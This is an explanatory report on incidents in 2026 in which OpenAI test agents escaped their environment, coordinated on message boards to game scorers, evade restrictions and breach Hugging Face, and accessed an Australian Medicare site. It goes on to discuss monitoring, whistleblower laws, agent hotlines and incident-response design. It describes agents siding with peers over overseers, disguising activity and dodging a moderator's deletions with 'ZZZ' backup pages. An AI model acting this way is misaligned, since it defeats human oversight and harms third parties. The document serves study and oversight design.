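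Missing information matters more for the decision to restart. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet some of its responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI does not say whether anyone told the on-call staff about the May observation. If they had known that agents had already reached the internet, the June alert might have worried them more.

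Even without the message board, there was good reason to delay restarting the evaluations. Responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, but evaluations resumed two days later. In the meantime, OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the service's developer about the flaw. In making these repairs, OpenAI treated the software as the main problem. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

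OpenAI's later web page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. A security team that finds a vulnerability will fix it, but may leave it to someone else to ask why hundreds of agents were looking for a way in. If no one else has that job, the question can go unasked even when everyone on the team does good work.

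Which of these explanations is right depends on what particular employees knew and thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. An investigator would want to see the 27 June messages, find out who read them, and ask the person who approved the restart what would have made them refuse.

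Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system to test whether better monitoring would have helped. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During a separate incident in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

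The September case is better evidence because it was not a replay of an incident the company had already studied. Neither result shows how often the system raises false alarms, which would affect how seriously staff take it. An alert also only gives staff a chance to act. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and someone investigated it, but the run continued.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he learned about the scale of the incident from a message. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), a member of the security team told him they had seen nothing like it in their career. The published dates suggest that the information was slow to get from the teams that saw the first signs to the leaders who had to decide whether evaluations could safely resume.

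### Agents that told nobody

The agents were also monitors, since each could see what the others were posting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

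Many agents did so even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They thought the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and they were inclined to help their "peers". They partly understood the norm against breaking into other people's systems, but their attachment to the group mattered more to them.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that METR's automated search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting humans to the hacking. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so even six would be fewer than one in 200. One agent refused to take part because it had concluded that the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to deceive people into giving the agents access, though it had earlier given the group credentials and helped start the attack.

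Most of the agents apparently kept quiet about the attack without considering whether to report it to a person. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put far more effort into fooling the test's automated scorer.

These counts may be too low because the investigators searched the transcripts with AI models that they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts also came only from agents that had taken part in the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and any that noticed the board but stayed away would not be in the sample. The results therefore don't show how often agents in general would refuse.

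It is also unclear what a complaint would have achieved. The agents often described plainly what they were doing in their written reasoning, which OpenAI stored. OpenAI could therefore learn about the attack without an informer, but only if someone read the transcripts in time. It has since planned a procedure for such incidents that covers concerns raised by automated monitors and employees but does not mention complaints from agents.

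### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but the terms excluded OpenAI's response. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, or the test. METR lists the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation among the topics that were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, after the two decisions that most needed explaining.

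METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the general terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave it more transcripts.

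METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. AI researcher David Krueger, quoted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), argues that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness because the shuttle programme paid for much of their work.

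The arrangement still produced information that no outsider could have obtained alone, including more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. This information is good evidence about the agents, but the investigators did not check OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew on 5 July.

### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had used a public website as a message board that spring. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents exchanged advice on cheating at their tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and disguising what they were doing.

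The wiki's moderator was the first person known to have dealt with the agents. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator noticed spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. The agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". The moderator could delete what the agents wrote but had no control over the agents, and each deletion showed them what to avoid next.

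The date OpenAI learned of the episode is disputed. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks before the article appeared and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to Nolan, the researchers saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story but did not say when it had found out. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

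Seetharaman and Satter reported that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at the broader pattern. Four people familiar with the matter said that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted these efforts. OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident". The spokesperson added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

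The software developer Simon Willison called this denial specific and quite narrow. It covers the legal team, but the sources also described resistance from other people. It also refers to investigating "the incident", but the alleged dispute was about looking beyond one incident. However, the sources are anonymous, and Reuters did not describe what anyone said to the investigators. If a manager told them to finish the Hugging Face report before starting a larger inquiry, colleagues might have disagreed about whether that was obstructive or sensible.

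If the sources are right, the investigators noticed a pattern and raised it, but other people decided how far they could pursue it. This is harder for outsiders to see than a refusal to stop a test, because the company can truthfully say it is investigating.

Later discoveries strengthened the case for a wider inquiry. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six groups of independent investigators had found agents using more than ten other websites. OpenAI then carried out a much larger review. According to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

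In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cites NBC News. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Bonta argued that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment with too little supervision, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

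Altman called the breach "a complete mistake" but rejected the state's description of events, Infobae reports. California alleges that people with authority knew the danger and went ahead, while OpenAI says its incident leaders lacked important information. The gap between 80 and 27 could reflect concealment or, in part, differences in how each side counts incidents. A court could order OpenAI to produce the records needed to find out.

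### Access to Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

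The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI found out about the access sometime in August, 10 to 40 days before the email. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing the access, so a rule requiring immediate reporting would have shortened the delay by less than half.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He gave two reasons for how the company had handled the notice:

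- Staff wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected, ACS reports.
- Staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, not ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

Kwon conceded that the response was "not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency had not noticed the breach and so could not complain about it. Until the email arrived, Australia depended entirely on the company whose agent was at fault to report it.

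Kwon's answers suggest that OpenAI showed poor judgement about when to write to the agency and whom to address. A lack of authority doesn't explain this delay well, since OpenAI needed nobody's permission to write. Writing to a general inbox then made the news less likely to quickly reach a minister or anyone else who could order a wider search of government systems.

An early, incomplete warning may be the quickest way to establish the facts, because the agency holds records that OpenAI can't see. Waiting for facts before sending a warning is still sometimes reasonable, since a company that warns about every odd entry in its records could send security staff at many organisations looking for breaches that never happened. OpenAI said that its agent had reached no personal health records, and the government is carrying out its own review.

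OpenAI's later conduct suggests it could have moved faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests. He said this had let it tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI said afterwards that it had flagged her ChatGPT account before the attack but had not told the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (CityNews, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the account and that she had opened a second one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the company's failure to notify the police.

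These points are not in dispute. What happened inside the company is. Families of the victims filed lawsuits in April, and teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) summarises the sequence that the September complaints allege:

1. About eight months before the attack, an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning".
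2. An internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended sending them to the police.
3. In June 2025, company leaders vetoed the recommendation and deactivated the account.

The mother of one wounded child says 12 employees argued for contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, much of the account of the internal debate comes from employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The September complaints say the decision was Chris Lehane's, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. The denial does not establish who made the decision or whether the safety team recommended calling the police.

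OpenAI said after the attack that it refers users to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that threshold. Privacy is a serious argument for a high threshold. People use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, describe frightening thoughts and vent anger, and a mistaken report could bring armed officers to the home of a distressed teenager. People who expect the company to report them may also stop asking ChatGPT for help.

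Invented figures can illustrate how a lower threshold for reporting users to the police might harm innocent people. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 violent conversations, and five of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict test, the reviewers report 100 users, including four of the five. Under a looser test, they report 1,000, including all five. The looser test finds one more attacker but exposes 899 more innocent people to a police inquiry. Many people would accept that harm to prevent a massacre, especially if the police began with a discreet check.

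Requiring a threat to be "imminent" also leaves the police little time to act and rules out some warnings that arrive early enough to be useful. The attack came about eight months after the alleged warning, so even a serious plan might not have looked imminent in June 2025. According to the families' complaints, staff had judged the threat credible and specific. If so, the disagreement may have been more about how imminent the danger had to be than about whether it was real.

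OpenAI could ban the account, but doing so could not stop an attack and did not keep the user off ChatGPT. Only the police or someone close to her could have intervened in person. The plaintiffs say that the staff who saw the danger had no authority to send the conversations to the police, and that the leaders who had this authority received a clear recommendation and judged it wrongly. OpenAI says it applied its threshold to what it knew at the time. Neither version depends on information failing to reach the people who decided.

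Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as saying it has since strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats of violence and how it detects people who return after a ban. Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that British Columbia's government also sued the company, in September, asserting that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. That depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025, whether the law would have let them act, and whether intervening then would still have made a difference the following February.

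## Reporting rules in force and designs for AI oversight

If an OpenAI engineer had seen the alert of 27 June 2026 and disagreed with the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue, she could have reported it to the European Commission or California's Attorney General. The Commission had opened a reporting tool for AI company insiders seven months earlier. Either office might have read her report carefully, but it is much less likely that either would have stopped the agents before they broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

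### What a report to a regulator can start

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply AI models and systems in Europe. People with a professional connection to such a company, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, can use the Act's whistleblower tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the Commission's AI Office through a secure inbox. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, that tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

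The table compares the EU tool with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, and with a bill before the US Congress.

| | EU whistleblower tool | California's SB 53 | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Open, with legal protection since August | In force since January | Pending |
| Who may report | People who work with or for an AI provider | Employees whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
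| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Deadline for a reply | 7 working days to acknowledge, 3 to 6 months for feedback | Monthly updates on internal reports only | None |
| Recipient's new power over a model | Restriction or withdrawal from the EU market | None, though the Attorney General can seek fines | None |
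| Models used only inside a company | Mostly outside the Act | Covered | Covered |

The AI Office also has 14 working days to say whether it is competent to handle a report. If the engineer had written on 27 June, a Saturday, she could have expected an acknowledgement by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations. The answer about competence would have been due by 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The staff could move faster in an emergency, but these deadlines are only for answering the reporter, and the Office could meet all of them without doing anything about the model.

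Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the unreleased prototype that did much of the hacking in July probably fell outside it.

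AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI insiders, welcomed the tool but noted that the Office has yet to prove it can enforce the Act. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all the reports. A small group protects a reporter's identity better than a large one, but it could fall behind if a scandal led to hundreds of reports at once. Staff in California, where many of the engineers closest to the most capable models work, can use the tool too, but EU law would not protect them from retaliation. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

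SB 53 has the advantage of covering what happens inside the company. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. It is arguable whether the exception covers the Hugging Face case, since the agents were taking a hacking test but nobody had asked them to escape from it.

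The law's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. It covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so a member of the on-call team might qualify but an accountant who overheard the same conversation would not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An engineer whose main concern is a break-in at another company would have to show how it points to a danger on that scale.

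SB 53 does more to address futility inside the company. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation and its response, and normally pass the reports to its directors every quarter. Monthly updates are far too slow for a hacking incident. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the Act, which is less than two hours' revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year.

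### The bill before Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI dangers. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

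*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes why insiders want a law protecting AI whistleblowers. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and his colleagues were not illegal.

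The bill protects people who report breaches of federal law and also those who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. This phrase nearly describes an organisation that hears a warning and does nothing. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete it, because an employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee has no protection. OpenAI's lawyers could make this argument, because its staff investigated the June alert before deciding to let the test continue.

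The objection seems right about the uncertainty but may overstate the burden. The US Senate text protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct qualifies, so the engineer would only have to show that she had good reason to think her employer's response was inadequate. Deleting the phrase about the response would still be simpler, since she could then report the danger without judging what her employer had done about it.

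Gitau and colleagues identify several other gaps:

- An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 or another state AI law would not have federal protection on that ground.
- Employees of outside evaluation organisations would not have protection against the AI company they are testing.
- The bill does not explicitly mention unvested shares, which may be worth more to an engineer than her salary.
- The employee could wait months for relief, because the bill does not provide for an early order to stop the retaliation.
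- A company would pay compensation but no fine.

The critiques suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion a year. They also propose that when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption would help people who lost their jobs soon after complaining but can't see the emails in which managers discussed it. It could also lead some employees to file weak complaints when they expect to be dismissed for poor work. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, is an author of both critiques, and AIWI supports the bill.

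The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Even if the bill passes, an agency that receives a report would have no duty to reply and no new power to halt an AI model. In the model of the decision to report, the bill lowers *c*, the cost of speaking, but does little to raise *p*, the chance that anything happens.

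Other bills would add that power. Under the Frontier Act, introduced in July, the US commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could license independent organisations to assess how companies respond to the risks they detect. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to suspend or shut down advanced systems. There would then be both someone to report a danger and someone with the authority to act on the report, but a suspension would still depend on officials agreeing that the danger was imminent, a word that caused much difficulty in the Tumbler Ridge case.

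Senators have also discussed letting government auditors test models and involving federal courts when the government wants to block a release. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that a company could challenge such a block in court. This right matters because an official who can stop a product might do so by mistake or under political pressure. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which could weaken SB 53. President Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, so these powers may not become law for some time.

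### Channels inside AI companies

An internal channel can be much faster than a regulator, because the person who reads the complaint may be able to stop the work the same day. But that person may also have approved the work. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, staff could anonymously tell the company's Responsible Scaling Officer that it had broken its rules for developing dangerous models. The officer also decided, with the chief executive, whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it. The officer therefore had the authority to act on a report, but might have to admit a mistake to do so. Anthropic promised a route to its board for complaints about the officer's conduct, which helps if the person complaining knows that the officer was involved.

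According to OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. A board committee is more independent of a product launch but probably hears about most problems later. For the June alert, it mattered whether the person on call that night could have telephoned someone with the power to overrule the decision.

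In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works there every day could see alerts as they arrive, whereas METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the damage had occurred. Presence alone is not enough, since NASA's safety representatives were present but silent before the loss of Columbia. What evaluators can achieve will depend on their contracts. An evaluator who can only report at the end of the quarter has little influence over an experiment that ends within days, so evaluators would need a phone number for someone who must respond. They would also need access to the records of internal tests and a right to publish without the company's approval.

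The gap in the US bill also means that evaluators whom the companies neither employ nor pay as contractors might have no protection when they report a failed test, even though they have the best view of it. An evaluator's employer may also hesitate to support her if it hopes to test the next model.

### Hotlines that AI agents can use

Two hotlines for AI agents received press coverage in September 2026, including in Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents that have almost no internet access. In some test environments, an agent can fetch a web page but not send a message. It can still report by writing its message into the address of the page it requests, which the hotline's computer records, as Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* explains. The AI Agent Hotline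 serves agents with full internet access, which can send a report directly and choose to make it public.

Like a person, an AI agent has to decide whether to trust whoever receives its report. Greenblatt publishes encryption keys in several places and tells agents not to trust the keys if the copies don't match. The agent also has to know that a hotline exists. The AI Agent Hotline offers text that developers can paste into an agent's instructions so that it reports credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or stolen passwords.

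By mid-September the hotlines had recorded three reports from agents, two of them about Hugging Face, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. Three reports are too few to show whether agents will use the hotlines honestly. If the two about Hugging Face arrived after July, they might help investigators but could not have prevented the attack. We also can't calculate a reporting rate, because we don't know how many agents saw misconduct and had a hotline's address.

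Human researchers read the reports, but they have no authority over the company running the agents. They can email its security team or, if that fails, alert the press. A researcher who received a message about agents attacking an unnamed company would have to work out whose agents they were, then decide whether the report was true without access to either company's records. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are a reason to check before publishing an accusation.

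Greenblatt's hotline lets an agent complain by putting text into a web address, which is a security risk because the agent could leak a password the same way. OpenAI plans two separate layers of network isolation for risky work, which could also block the hotline. A company could solve this by running its own channel inside the isolated environment and forwarding copies of complaints to an independent outside evaluator. The agent could then complain without internet access.

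A complaint that other agents can see may have some effect even if nobody in authority reads it. In the Google DeepMind study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, and many copied one agent's method of getting credit for problems it had not solved. After one agent publicly exposed the cheating, a growing number joined what the lead researcher, Davide Paglieri, called the "resistance", Diario Popular reports. Peer pressure could be useful when a human is slow to respond. But it could also lead hundreds of agents to support a false accusation, and on OpenAI's message board it helped the attack.

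Some agents choose recipients for themselves. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier printed an email from a sender that described itself as a Claude agent with 24 hours to raise the balance of a digital wallet to $10. The agent may have found him because he is well known, but he could not revoke its access or change its task. An agent in this position probably needs a way to reach someone who can.

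### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes a plan that covers both who can act on an alert and how quickly. AI models read other models' written reasoning and actions, looking for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round security. OpenAI wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

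When OpenAI's staff are unsure, the rule would require evidence that the activity is safe, whereas Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger. The June responders had linked the alert to the agents' message board, so they could not reasonably have called it a false alarm. If the rule had applied, they should have paused the run.

OpenAI's rule applies to severe alerts from the system that monitors reasoning, but the original alert came from a security tool and was about one computer searching for open connections on others. A similar alert today might not page anyone if the software ranks it as minor. OpenAI also says it is still working on its plan to define severity levels and its tools for stopping a whole class of tests. Another tool would end a test automatically if the people on call did not answer.

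The obvious drawback is unneeded pauses. Suppose staff receive ten severe alerts a day and can't clear two of them within 30 minutes. If each of the two resulting pauses lasts four hours, the company loses eight hours of experiments every day. A team under pressure to finish might start dismissing doubtful alerts as false. An outside evaluator would learn more from checking a random sample of those decisions than from counting pauses.

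OpenAI also plans to name the people who can isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. This addresses the poorly informed restart of 7 July by making someone responsible for the approval. Restarts would be safer if the approver had no stake in finishing the tests, as the Columbia board wanted for its technical authority, and if the team that found the problem had to confirm in writing that the repair covered it.

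### Stopping agents and undoing their work

A company can easily pause an experiment when it runs every agent involved. But on the open internet, an agent may work for one firm, use another firm's model and cause damage at a third. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* proposes giving agents revocable identities. An agent would identify itself when a website or another agent asked, and would lose access if its identity were revoked.

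The Hugging Face incident shows why separate identities matter. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same password for the internal service that became their message board. Revoking that password would have cut off every agent that used it, including those doing honest work, and the records would not easily show which agent had done what. Separate identities also make a suspension harder to evade. Without them, an operator can restart the same model under a new name within seconds. But whoever controls the identities can exclude people. A dominant company that ran the system might revoke the identities of a competitor's agents more readily than those of its own.

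Alan Chan and colleagues proposed two other tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Incident reporting would collect information from people and agents about harmful actions, and rollbacks would undo those actions. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, and a software company can restore yesterday's version of a file. Each rollback needs a record of what changed and someone entitled to reverse it. Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a medical record to a stranger, though a company can cancel a leaked password before anyone uses it.

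In the Institutional AI framework, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested in their market experiment, the program that enforces the rules also keeps a log that it can add to but not rewrite. A later reviewer could use the log to see why a firm paid a fine and whether the evidence supported it, though the program can still enforce only what it can measure.

### An accident investigator for AI

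More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, are developing a system for companies to share what they learn from incidents with AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the draft timetable for members:

1. Tell the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. Send a confidential report to the exchange within four business days.
3. Publish the preliminary facts within 30 days, when appropriate.
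4. Give an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also have to keep records of the instructions, actions and permissions of the agents involved. A company would have to report an incident even if it believed the target was simulated. If OpenAI had been a member when it discovered its agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal, the draft timetable would have required it to notify the government sooner and submit the confidential report within four days.

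The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would analyse incidents and recommend better controls, but it could not order anyone to stop or enter a company to collect evidence. An Nvidia executive compared SAFE to NASA's aviation reporting system, and an agent's records to an aircraft's flight recorder. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, which gives them a reason to come forward. SAFE would offer no such protection, so lawyers might advise companies to say as little as possible.

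Proposals for an independent AI investigator draw on another aviation body, the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can demand evidence after a crash, determines the probable cause and publishes its findings. It does not regulate or fine airlines, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, but may reject them. An AI investigator with these powers could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, a question outside METR's terms.

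A body that investigates AI incidents would start work after the harm. It might help prevent the next incident, but someone would still need the power to stop the current one. It would also need experts, many of whom work for AI companies or hope to. The aviation board invites manufacturers to contribute technical knowledge to its investigations but excludes them from the analysis that decides the cause. An AI investigator would probably need a similar division, because the company's own staff may be the only people who understand how an unreleased model works.

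### From complaint to remedy

One procedure can combine the proposals. In a hypothetical example, a surveying firm uses 200 AI agents to check the soil at an old factory where a developer wants to build houses. At 9 a.m., Agent 12 notices that Agent 47 has recorded 40 samples as free of lead without opening the laboratory's files. Other agents have already used those results to decide where the gardens will go.

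Agent 12 reports the 40 results. The firm's software attaches the record of which files Agent 47 opened, because an agent that wanted to remove a rival could invent the evidence if it supplied the record itself. This makes false reports easier to detect but doesn't stop them. The firm shouldn't reject every report that the record doesn't support, because Agent 47 might have opened the files and then ignored them. It can put reports with weaker evidence further down the queue.

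The report goes to a named duty reviewer, who has until 11 a.m. to respond. If she doesn't, it goes to her deputy and the software suspends Agent 47. A name and a deadline prevent everyone from assuming that someone else is dealing with the problem, but the reviewer may still get more reports than she has time to judge. If 60 arrive daily and each takes ten minutes, she can judge 48 in an eight-hour shift, and after five days 60 are waiting. An agent could also flood the queue to make her miss the deadline and get a rival suspended automatically. The firm would have to limit how many urgent reports one agent can file, and add reviewers when there are too many honest reports.

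She now has to decide whether to suspend Agent 47 before she knows the truth. Suppose that a day's suspension costs the firm $2,000 in delayed work and that leaving the agent running would cause $50,000 of damage if the report is right. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the report is right exceeds

2,000 / 50,000 = 4%.

If the possible damage were only $5,000, the threshold would be 40%. A serious but doubtful report can therefore justify a short pause, though not a permanent removal. She suspends the agent for 24 hours by revoking its identity, and the suspension ends automatically unless someone renews it with reasons. Suspensions also stop some honest agents from working and delay their customers.

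The firm also marks the 40 results as provisional, along with everything that depends on them. This requires a record of which later results used which earlier ones. The mark can spread quickly. If three plans used the disputed results, three documents used each plan, and three more used each of those, then 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 pieces of work become provisional. Stopping all of them could halt the project over a clerical error. Staff can therefore continue work that the firm can later undo, such as drafting the brochure, but nobody may pour concrete or sell a house based on a provisional result.

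The next morning, another reviewer hears the challenge. The operator of Agent 47 argues that the agent had received the laboratory's figures by message and didn't need to open the files. The reviewer asks the laboratory for its own records, as the SEC's examiners should have done with Madoff's trades. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false results, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false result only 1% of the time. If they rely on the same AI summary, or both report to the manager who promised the developer an early answer, the figure could stay close to 10%. A reviewer from another office is less likely to be swayed by the people under review, but she may need a day to understand the site.

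The laboratory's records show lead in six of the 40 samples. The reviewer reverses those six results, keeps the 34 correct ones and orders new garden plans. She extends Agent 47's suspension until someone finds out why it didn't check. If the records had supported the agent, she would have restored its access, removed the provisional marks and recorded the report as mistaken. She must also have the power to reopen plans the firm has already sent to the developer, because he will build from them.

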